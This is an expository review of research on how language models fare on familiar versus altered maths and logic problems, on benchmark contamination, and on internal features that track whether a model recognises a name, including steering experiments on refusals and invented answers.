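Unlike questions about birthplaces and film directors, which mostly test what a model has retained, mathematics and logic problems also test whether it can work out an answer. Familiarity can mislead on these problems too, because textbooks and websites print the same types of problem many times, usually with the same solutions. An altered problem is a well-known problem changed to look the same but need a different solution or answer, like the arithmetic problems in which Reder and Ritter switched the operator. On the familiarity account, a model's confidence should stay high after such a change, even if its accuracy falls.

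### Common and rare numbers

The first evidence came from simple arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each whole number of up to six digits occurs in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public corpus, and tested three open models trained on it. Each model received a few worked examples and then answered questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", with the first number below 100 and the second at most 50.

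Given two worked examples, GPT-J answered 35.9% of the multiplications correctly. Its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on problems whose first number was in the most frequent tenth than on those whose first number was in the least frequent tenth, so it answered at most 22.4% of the rarer group correctly. For addition, its accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, so they were not missing from the model's training data.

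Extra examples mostly helped with common numbers. In a harder version, a # sign replaced the operator, and the model had to infer from the examples whether to add or multiply. Going from 2 to 16 examples raised its accuracy on addition problems from 7.8% to 26.2%, but the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers also grew, from 18.1 to 38.5 points. Converting decades to years was an exception: with 16 examples, GPT-J got every question right, so the gap disappeared. The task only requires putting a zero on the end, so frequency may stop mattering once a model has a procedure that works for every number.

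Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused the errors. Common numbers are often small or round, and 20 × 18 is easier than 83 × 18 regardless of how often those numbers appear in the training text.

### Common and rare versions of one task

A cleaner comparison uses two tasks that need the same steps but differ in how often they appear in text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several such pairs in *Embers of Autoregression*. One pair used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The most common shifts on the web are 1, which is the simplest illustration; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, which internet forums use to hide text. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on this pair and others.

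| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Spell a word from a list of words | First letter of each | 76% | Second letter of each | 3% |
| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
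| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin, with the ending "-ay" | 39% | Invented variant, with the ending "-uv" | 13% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples of it appear wherever people write for an international audience. McCoy and colleagues also tested two tasks that are about equally common, sorting numbers in ascending and descending order. Web text mentions descending order for numbers only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, whereas it mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

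Some of these pairs may differ in difficulty as well as frequency. For example, picking out the second letter of a word could be harder for a model that reads whole words as single tokens. Difficulty explains the shift cipher results less easily. A shift of 2 needs less counting than a shift of 3, yet GPT-4 almost never decoded it. It scored at least 50% on each of the three common shifts and below 3% on all the others.

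The errors were also hard to spot. Given a sentence encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 gave a fluent but unrelated reply, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Accuracy also depended on how familiar the answer was. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Confidence based on token probabilities would probably share this bias, since a model gives ordinary sentences higher probabilities than odd ones.

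### A reasoning model on the same tasks

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to solve problems by writing out a long chain of steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. For each of the five types of task they compared, it scored about the same on the common and rare versions.

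Many of these scores were close to 100%, so the tests may have been too easy to reveal a difference, and the team made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 equally well when the hidden sentence was likely, but did worse on the shift of 12 when the sentence was unlikely. Accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

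OpenAI hid the model's reasoning but reported its length, which provided a second measure of difficulty. o1-preview was right 100% of the time when it spelled words from first letters and 99.9% of the time when it used second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters. Anyone who took long reasoning as a sign of doubt would have wrongly distrusted those answers. This failure is expected under the familiarity account when a model can answer an unfamiliar question. But on three of the five types of task, the model used almost the same number of tokens for both versions.

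### New names and numbers in school problems

These tasks vary how common a procedure is, while other tests change a particular well-known problem. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 test problems from GSM8K, a popular set of over 8,000 school word problems, and turned them into templates with variable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each problem, giving 50 new sets of 100, and compared the scores of 25 models on the original problems with their scores on the new sets.

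Changing only the names made little difference to average accuracy, and changing the numbers lowered it more. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the model's average on the new sets, often by more than one standard deviation. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and larger for Gemma 2 (9 billion) and several other small models. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original test problems may have leaked into the models' training data.

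The paper also treats the variation between the 50 sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. The best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 and by around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But chance alone could produce differences this large. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 16 points. The range would be somewhat smaller if some problems were much harder than others. The comparison with the original problems also depends on a single set of 100 that every model answered. If the numbers in that set happened to be easy, all 25 models would score higher on it, so the 21 models are not 21 independent pieces of evidence.

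Harder arithmetic is a less likely explanation for the fall, because Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original range and checked that the models could still do the arithmetic accurately. They also made some problems longer by adding one or two conditions, such as a further price cut after 25 minutes of a phone call, and accuracy fell with each addition. Longer problems need more steps, so this result is evidence about difficulty, not familiarity.

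They then added details that sound relevant but do not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini.

Reciting a memorised solution would have given the right answer, so it does not explain these errors. A more likely explanation is a general habit learned from school problems, which seldom include a number that the solution doesn't use. The wording is also slightly ambiguous, since a reader may wonder why the small kiwis are mentioned if they don't matter. To test whether the models could learn to ignore such details, the team added to the prompt eight solved versions of the same problem without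 the extra detail. Most models' accuracy stayed low, although some of the weaker models improved considerably.

### Problems that need a new solution

The most direct test of altered problems changes the method needed to solve them. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started from the hardest problems in MATH, a well-known set drawn from American high-school competitions. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem, changing as little text as possible. The original method still solved one version but not the other. The right answer changed in both, so a model that repeated the old answer would always be wrong. After quality checks, 279 problems remained.

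In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three are in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but the second presenter must also be in the middle. This is true for one in three of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the altered problem to the original and answered 1/12.

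The table shows accuracy for eight of the 18 models, with falls in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Original method still works | New method needed | Fall from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 14.3 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% | 21.1 |
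| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math (7 billion parameters) | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 26.5 |

The three reasoning models lost less accuracy than the others. The fairest comparison is between o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were about equally accurate on the originals. On problems that kept the original method, o1-preview lost no accuracy, while Gemini lost five points. On problems that needed a new method, o1-preview lost six points fewer than Gemini. However, the change looks larger for the strongest models when measured as a relative increase in errors. The error rate of o1-mini almost quadrupled, from 5.7% to 21.5%, while GPT-4o's did not quite double, so someone who had learned to trust o1-mini on standard problems would be more surprised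 by the change.

All these models date from around 2024, and current ones are much better at mathematics, so the drops in performance are weak evidence of how today's models would do on the same problems.

Much of the fall comes from difficulty. When Huang and colleagues altered a problem so that it needed a new method, they also made it harder, for instance by raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number too large for brute force. To separate difficulty from memorisation, they read 20 errors from each of two models, all on problems where the model failed the hard version but solved one of the easier ones. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, where the model kept the original assumptions or applied the original technique without checking that it still fitted. With only 20 errors, the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere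 from about 20% to 60%. If 40% is right, o1-mini applied an old solution to about 8 in every 100 altered problems.

Huang and colleagues also found that putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt could lower accuracy on the hard version. This experimentally increases familiarity, as the pleasantness ratings did for people, but it also gives the model a solution to copy. The WinoGrande experiment by Wei and colleagues is stronger evidence that exposure itself can cause this kind of harm.

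The pattern also appears outside competition mathematics. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports that when a 2025 benchmark changed key conditions in simple reasoning tasks that combine text and images, models tended to recite familiar solutions instead of reasoning.

### Test questions in the training data

Benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, makes a model look more accurate on the benchmark than it would be on new questions of the same kind. MATH-Perturb offers a way to estimate the size of this effect because MATH has an official training set, which developers may freely use, and a test set, which they are supposed to leave out of training. Huang and colleagues altered problems from both sets. The table compares the originals with the altered versions that can still be solved by the original method.

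| Model | Training set, original | Training set, altered | Test set, original | Test set, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 models | 56% | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| MetaMath (13 billion parameters) | 32% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 45% | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| o1-mini | 94% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

On average, small changes lowered the models' accuracy by four points on training problems and hardly at all on test problems, as one would expect if exposure to the exact problem explains the loss. The loss varied widely between models. MetaMath, a small model built for mathematics, lost most of its accuracy on the training problems when the numbers changed, while o1-mini lost almost none.

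Contamination matters for confidence because researchers often adjust or check a model's confidence on well-known benchmarks. If a developer had fitted a correction for MetaMath using the original training problems, the model's average confidence would have been near its 32% accuracy on those problems. On slightly changed problems, the model would then have been overconfident by about 25 points, even with no mistake in the fitting.

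The loss of accuracy on changed problems could matter less if the model's raw confidence also dropped. A model usually gives memorised text a higher probability, so its token probabilities may distinguish a leaked problem from a fresh one. Accuracy figures can't show whether confidence drops on the changed problems or how far that offsets the lost accuracy.

### Wording and scoring

Accuracy can also fall when the problem stays the same and only the way it is written changes. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when McCoy and colleagues wrote them in digits, 35% when they wrote them as words in capital letters, and 17% when they wrote them as words in alternating capital and small letters. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli found in *Lexical Popularity* (2026) that models do better on many language tasks when the words of the test overlap more with the pretraining text,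 and that changes of wording that keep the meaning can lower their performance. The effect was stronger for tasks that depend on understanding or reasoning than for those that depend on grammar.

Word frequency can also mislead a model about logic. The sentence "Ann whispered to Ben" implies "Ann talked to Ben", but the reverse does not follow. General verbs such as "talk" are usually more common than specific ones such as "whisper", so an inference from a rarer verb to a more common one is more often valid. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, divided a standard test into cases where this rule of thumb gives the right answer and cases where it gives the wrong one. Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) had an AUC, which measures how well a model's scores separate valid from invalid inferences, of 74.0 on the first group and 61.7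 on the second.

Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on a large set of inferences. Its score rose to 85.2 on cases where the rule of thumb works, but only to 62.5 on cases where the rule fails. Nearly all the improvement came on cases that frequency already favoured, so an ordinary benchmark would have overstated what the model had learned. Cheng and colleagues took word frequencies from general lists rather than the models' own training data, so the link to pretraining frequency is indirect.

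Some drops in accuracy come from errors in scoring. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models to reason before answering multiple-choice science questions, but their scoring program still read only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy appeared to drop from 79.6% to 14.2%. When they searched the same replies for the final answer, accuracy was 75.5%. A researcher who changes a problem's format could mistake a scoring error like this for a failure of reasoning. Faulty answer keys probably don't explain the drops on MATH-Perturb, because Huang and colleagues checked by hand every problem where o1-mini's answer differed from theirs.

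### Confidence on both versions of a problem

The familiarity account makes a claim about confidence, so testing it requires measuring the model's confidence and accuracy on both the original and the altered problem. The following figures are invented.

| Problems | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Altered | 60% | 92% | 32 points |

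Here accuracy falls by 30 points and confidence by only 3, so overconfidence grows by 27 points. If confidence had followed the model's ability, it would also have fallen by about 30 points, and overconfidence would have stayed near 5. A 30-point fall in accuracy is large but plausible, since Qwen2.5-Math lost slightly more in MATH-Perturb.

Even this result would not prove the familiarity account, because models tend to be more overconfident on hard problems of any kind. The test needs a third set of problems that are as hard as the altered ones but do not resemble anything famous. Suppose the model also gets 60% of these right. If its confidence on them is 90%, it is overconfident by 30 points even without familiarity, and the altered problems' resemblance to famous ones adds only 2 points. If its confidence is 70%, the resemblance adds 22 points.

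Researchers should also record which wrong answers repeat the original one, because a model's confidence could come from remembering the old solution rather than from the problem's familiar look. Schunn and colleagues had to answer the same objection. If a model is highly confident only when it gives the original answer, its confidence probably comes from the old solution. If it is just as confident in other wrong answers, the problem's familiar look is a better explanation.

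Once a model has written out an argument that ends in 1/12, it will almost certainly give 1/12 as its final answer, whether or not the argument is sound. The token probability of the final answer is therefore a poor measure of confidence for models that reason at length. Stated confidence and the share of repeated attempts that agree both avoid this problem.

### The evidence on confidence so far

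None of the altered-problem studies described here measured confidence on both the original and altered versions. The claim that familiarity inflates confidence on altered problems is therefore an inference from separate findings that accuracy falls on such problems and that stated confidence often changes little with difficulty.

The second finding has reasonable support. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models were overconfident overall, stating an average confidence of 88% across several sets of questions but answering 79% correctly. One set had four levels of difficulty, and stated confidence did not adjust enough between them. On easy questions that allowed a 20-year margin of error, models were underconfident, stating 80.5% confidence but answering 92.0% correctly. Stated confidence still rose with accuracy, and this relationship was stronger for reasoning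 models.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found a more extreme version in small models. On MMLU-Pro, a hard benchmark with ten options per question, five models were right between 16% and 29% of the time. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than their token-probability confidence. On four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probability or better. An average stated confidence of 92% on altered problems, as in the invented example, would therefore not be surprising in a small model. Token-probability confidence would probably fall further. But nobody had altered the MMLU-Pro questions to look familiar, so difficulty alone can produce very large overconfidence, which is why the third set of problems matters.

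In 2023, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 how hard it had found 15 questions of the kinds it struggled with, such as decoding a cipher that shifts letters by 10. All 15 answers were wrong, because the team asked again in the two cases where GPT-4 was right the first time. It rated every question as 1 on a scale from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard). In one explanation it described counting letters as simple for a computer program, so it may have been rating the task in general and not its own ability. This fits the familiarity account, since a model that goes by the type of task would rate a rare cipher as easy as a common one. But the team didn't collect ratings for common versions or for questions GPT-4 got right, and if GPT-4 rated almost everything as 1, the ratings would contain no information about familiarity.

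One small result points the other way. Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the altered table problem 20 times. It was right in half of the attempts, and 30% of its mistakes, or about three attempts, came from turning the problem back into the original. Since no answer could have appeared in more than half of the attempts, confidence measured by agreement between them would have been at most 50%, which would have been a fair warning. A user who saw only one attempt, with a neat derivation ending in 1/12, would not have had that warning.

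## What the model's internal activity registers

A model's answer and the probability it assigns to that answer do not show whether its confidence came from the problem looking familiar or from a remembered solution. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can examine the steps between the question and the answer. So far they have mostly studied factual questions about people, films and places, where it is easier than in mathematics to establish what a model has retained.

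### Reading activity and changing it

The list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for famous names all lie to one side of the points for obscure names, the activity contains information about fame, and the line from one group to the other gives a direction in that space.

The simplest way to find such a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses the lists to tell two groups of prompts apart. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

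Sparse autoencoders find directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that researchers train to rebuild each list x from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each a measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. The training penalises nonzero values of a, so only a few of the many directions are active on any token. Researchers call each direction a feature and work out what it responds to by reading the text where it is active.

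To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the model's activity. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activity while the model is running (x becomes x + αd) and check whether the output changes. They can also block attention, the step in which a model moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Blocking it between a person's name and the end of the prompt makes the model answer without drawing on the name. The more the answer probabilities change, the more the answer depended on the name.

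### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separate known names from unknown ones. They worked mainly with the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They asked the model for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Each feature's score was the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names. To find general features, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types and kept the highest-ranked ones.

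A few features in the middle layers separated known from unknown names well for all four types. In the smaller model, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and on the film *12 Angry Men*, and another on "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs that came out after the models' training data ended.

These features respond to a name, not to a question, even though the labels depend on what the model answered correctly. A model reads from left to right, so its activity at the end of "When was the player LeBron James" is the same whether the next words are "born" or "vaccinated against measles". Many pages give his birth date, but few mention a measles vaccination. A feature at that point can register that the model has retained something about James, but not whether it has retained the fact needed to answer the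 question.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features in the chat version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained to decline some questions it could not answer. When they added the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

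These additions were about twice as large as the activity they were added to, so they show how the feature can affect refusals at extreme strength, not how much it ordinarily does. In another experiment, the team altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence of the feature's ordinary role.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it had been trained to decline questions. Chat training therefore seems to have linked refusal to a signal that already existed, much as Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning linked existing information to "I don't know".

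The signal also affects retrieval. In Gemma 2, certain attention components in later layers extract attributes from a name, and they attend more to known names than unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the known-name feature increased it. This resembles Koriat and Levy-Sadot's proposal that familiarity determines whether people begin to search their memory.

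### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, raise or lower one another's activity between the prompt and the answer. Its overview lists mechanisms that distinguish familiar entities from unfamiliar ones and determine whether the model answers a factual question or says it doesn't know. According to a reader's review, the paper's central idea is that the model declines by default unless features for known entities, such as those that respond to "Michael Jordan", inhibit the refusal.

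This gives three outcomes, depending on the name and the fact.

| Question | Known-name features | Default refusal | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar name | Inactive | Stays on | The model declines |
| Familiar name, fact retained | Active | Suppressed | A correct answer |
| Familiar name, fact not retained | Active | Suppressed | An invented answer |

The review's example of the third outcome is Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to activate the known-name features and suppress the default refusal even when the model lacks the information it needs. If someone asks for the title of his first school essay, the model has no title to retrieve, but with the refusal suppressed it produces whatever title its training makes most likely in that context. The same question about an unknown person would leave the default refusal active.

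The familiarity account predicts this failure for famous names paired with obscure facts. The same mechanism could also cause the opposite failure. If nothing else turned off the default, a model would decline to work out Ellen Gleditsch's age on New Year's Day 1900, even though the question includes her birth date.

The evidence comes from examples in one model, so it shows how such an error can arise but not how often it does. According to a summary on *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, the tracing method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, although the researchers checked their findings by suppressing or injecting features. Outsiders can't repeat the tracing on Claude because its weights are private, but Ferrando and colleagues' results on open models support the same general account. Both studies explain whether a model answers or declines, which is less detailed than how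 confident it is.

### Errors that come from real associations

Besides stopping a model from refusing, a familiar name can lead it to the wrong answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how often this happens in the base versions of the open models Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B. Each model completed 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth.

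They sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name. For every prompt, they blocked attention from the name and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted. A wrong answer counted as associated if the shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, and as unlinked otherwise. The examples in the table are their illustrations, not prompts from the dataset.

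| Kind of answer | Example | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Barack Obama studied in Chicago | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated error | Barack Obama was born in Chicago | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unlinked error | Brenda Johnston was born in Portland | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Obama was born in Honolulu, but many documents mention him together with Chicago. That association can lead the model to the right answer about his studies and the wrong one about his birthplace. It has no such association for Brenda Johnston, so Portland is just a plausible city.

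The team then tested how well different detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3. The first three detectors are probes trained on internal activity.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unlinked errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's representation | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's representation | 0.69 | 0.93 |
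| Token probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral showed the same gap. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed did no better than the best probe. This check had an AUROC of 0.62 on Llama 3's associated errors and 0.84 on its unlinked ones.

Token probability bears most directly on confidence. At 0.49, it ranks associated errors no lower than correct answers, so a user relying on it would get no warning. It does well on unlinked errors, but no better than the person's page views, which contain no information about the particular question. Familiarity could explain both results. But an associated error also depends on a specific link between a name and an answer, so confidence in it may come from that link rather than the name's fame. Cheang and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations.

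Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how they were defined. The team classed an error as associated if it depended on the name as much as a typical correct answer does, so, as they acknowledge, strong attention to the name is expected. As a separate check, they corrupted the representations of the name and of the last token. Both corruptions strongly changed correct answers and associated errors, but changed unlinked errors much less. The best probe still scored 0.69 on associated errors, so the activity may contain some information about correctness, though far too little to rely on.

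### What a recall signal is worth

Suppose a detector responds perfectly to recall and to nothing else, so that it is active on every correct answer and every associated error but on no unlinked error. On Llama 3's answers it would be active 3,506 + 1,406 = 4,912 times, and 71% of those answers would be correct, compared with 29% across all prompts. Its activity would therefore be evidence that an answer is correct, but it would be equally active on the 1,406 associated errors.

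The same detector would have an AUROC of 0.92. It would rank 7,381 of the 8,787 wrong answers below every correct answer and tie the other 1,406 with the correct answers. Counting ties as half gives (7,381 + 703) / 8,787. A signal that detects only whether the model is recalling something would therefore look like a very good lie detector on these questions. Its AUROC would fall to 0.5 on a set containing only correct answers and associated errors.

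The 71% is probably too high, because the cut-off for errors was the average for correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below that average. If half did, a detector using the same cut-off would be active on 1,753 correct answers and 1,406 wrong ones, so it would be right only 55% of the time it was active.

The calculation is also relevant to an earlier result from Ferrando and colleagues, who found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that was more active just before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature also responds to text about missing information, such as news that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It looks like a signal of uncertainty about the answer, which would favour the competence account, but the team did not separate errors by cause, and a feature that responded only to failed recall could reach the same score.

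Popularity changes the mix of errors. Cheang and colleagues sorted Llama 3's subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views and reported these shares for the lowest and highest groups:

| Page views | Correct | Associated errors | Unlinked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors make up about 1% of all errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. People who ask mainly about famous subjects will see fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will be the kind that detectors miss.

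Recall is about equally reliable in these two groups. About 83% of recalled answers are correct in the lowest group (a rough figure, since the shares are so small) and 79% in the highest. If the three groups cover all the prompts, the middle group must be below the overall figure of 71%. Recall may therefore be least reliable for moderately known people, whom a model has seen often enough to form associations but not often enough to learn the facts.

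### Training a model to decline

If associated errors look like correct answers internally, it should be hard to teach a model to refuse instead of making those errors while still giving the correct answers. Cheang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 to keep 1,000 correct answers and replace 1,000 errors with refusals. They did this separately for each kind of error and tested the fine-tuned models on 200 new prompts of each kind.

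After training on unlinked errors, the model declined 82% of new unlinked errors but only 28% of associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead helped little, since the model then declined only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unlinked ones.

The result limits what a developer can achieve with refusal training of this type, but it may depend on the size of the models and on the narrow task, in which the answer for three of the four relations is a relative's name. Larger models that retain more facts might distinguish more clearly between a person's actual birthplace and the city most associated with that person.

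### Famous athletes with invented titles

A study of Polish models found something close to the hypothetical detector that responds only to recall. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The prompts asked who or what something was, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians.

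Brzezinka measured how concentrated activity was across the neurons of a layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. If neuron i has activity aᵢ, its share is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σaⱼ², and the concentration is Σpᵢ². This equals 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.01 if 100 neurons contribute equally. This measure, or a closely related one based on entropy, separated famous names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00 in every model and category. A probe did slightly better. Brzezinka picked the best layer each time, which could produce a score of about 0.70 even with randomly shuffled labels, but the real scores were far higher.

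Invented names can differ from real ones in spelling, so a better test compares famous athletes with real but obscure ones. This comparison again gave AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. Obscure and invented athletes should be equally unfamiliar, but they were also partly separable (AUROC 0.70 to 0.82), so the signal partly reflects how the name looks.

The smallest model already had a nearly perfect signal but very little knowledge. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and used another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge them.

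| Model size | Signal separating famous from invented athletes (AUROC) | Athletes with five correct answers, strict judging | Same, lenient judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The small models usually identified the athlete correctly but then added achievements that never happened, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The strict judging also failed some answers only because a length limit had cut them off, which is why the lenient column matters. Under either standard, reliability rose steeply with model size, while the familiarity signal was already at its maximum.

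Among the 42 famous athletes, the signal did little to predict which answers would be wrong. Where there were enough right and wrong answers to compare, the concentration measures scored between 0.68 and 0.78, close to what picking the best layer can produce by chance. A probe scored 0.93 on the largest model, but the wrong-answer group had only nine athletes, and probes on the other models gave inconsistent results.

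Brzezinka reports that checking whether sampled answers agree in meaning predicts correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.87 on the largest model. But that test covered all 126 athletes, including the 84 obscure and invented ones. If every answer about those 84 counts as wrong, a signal that only separated famous names from the rest, and did so perfectly, would score 0.89. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agreement between answers measures anything beyond familiarity.

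### Degrees of fame

Most questions concern entities that are neither famous nor invented. A follow-up study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), used 1,200 real Polish entities spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, plus 240 invented ones. The twelve models came from four families. Bielik and PLLuM had extensive Polish training, while Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 are multilingual.

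A probe trained to separate the most viewed entities from invented ones gave each real entity a familiarity score. In the Polish model families, the score rose with page views, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57 depending on the model. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11, even in models with 12 or 14 billion parameters. The PLLuM models allow a more controlled comparison because they are existing models that were further pretrained on Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.10 in one original model to 0.28 in its Polish successor, and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another pair, which is good evidence that the signal depends on exposure.

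The score was also somewhat useful for predicting errors. Bielik's largest model answered 6% of questions correctly at the lowest level of page views and 68% at the highest. The probe separated the entities the model mostly got wrong from those it mostly got right with an AUROC of 0.76. Familiarity is a good proxy for what a model has retained over the full range of fame, but it varies little among famous names alone, which is consistent with the poor results on famous athletes.

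For the largest Bielik and Qwen3 models, the probe's score still helped predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and category. The probe may detect something about competence, or it may measure exposure better than page views do. The second explanation is likely for rare entities, since page views matched training counts poorly in Mozafari and colleagues' study.

### Between the signal and what a model says

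Of the largest models in the four families, only Gemma 4 declined to answer any questions. It declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of those about cities. The other three gave 1,600 answers each without declining once, although probes could separate real from invented names in all of them with AUROCs of at least 0.86. Spelling explains some of this separation, since a classifier given only the letters of a name reached 0.79, but these models still had a usable warning signal that did not lead them to decline.

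Brzezinka also steered Gemma 4 by pushing its internal activity along a familiarity direction, the average activity for famous athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%, and pushing towards "familiar" reduced refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero. The model then wrote fluent biographies of athletes who do not exist. Random directions of the same size never caused a refusal and mostly produced garbled text. As Brzezinka notes, the push applied throughout the answer, so the experiment does not establish that the model's ordinary refusals depend on how it processes the name.

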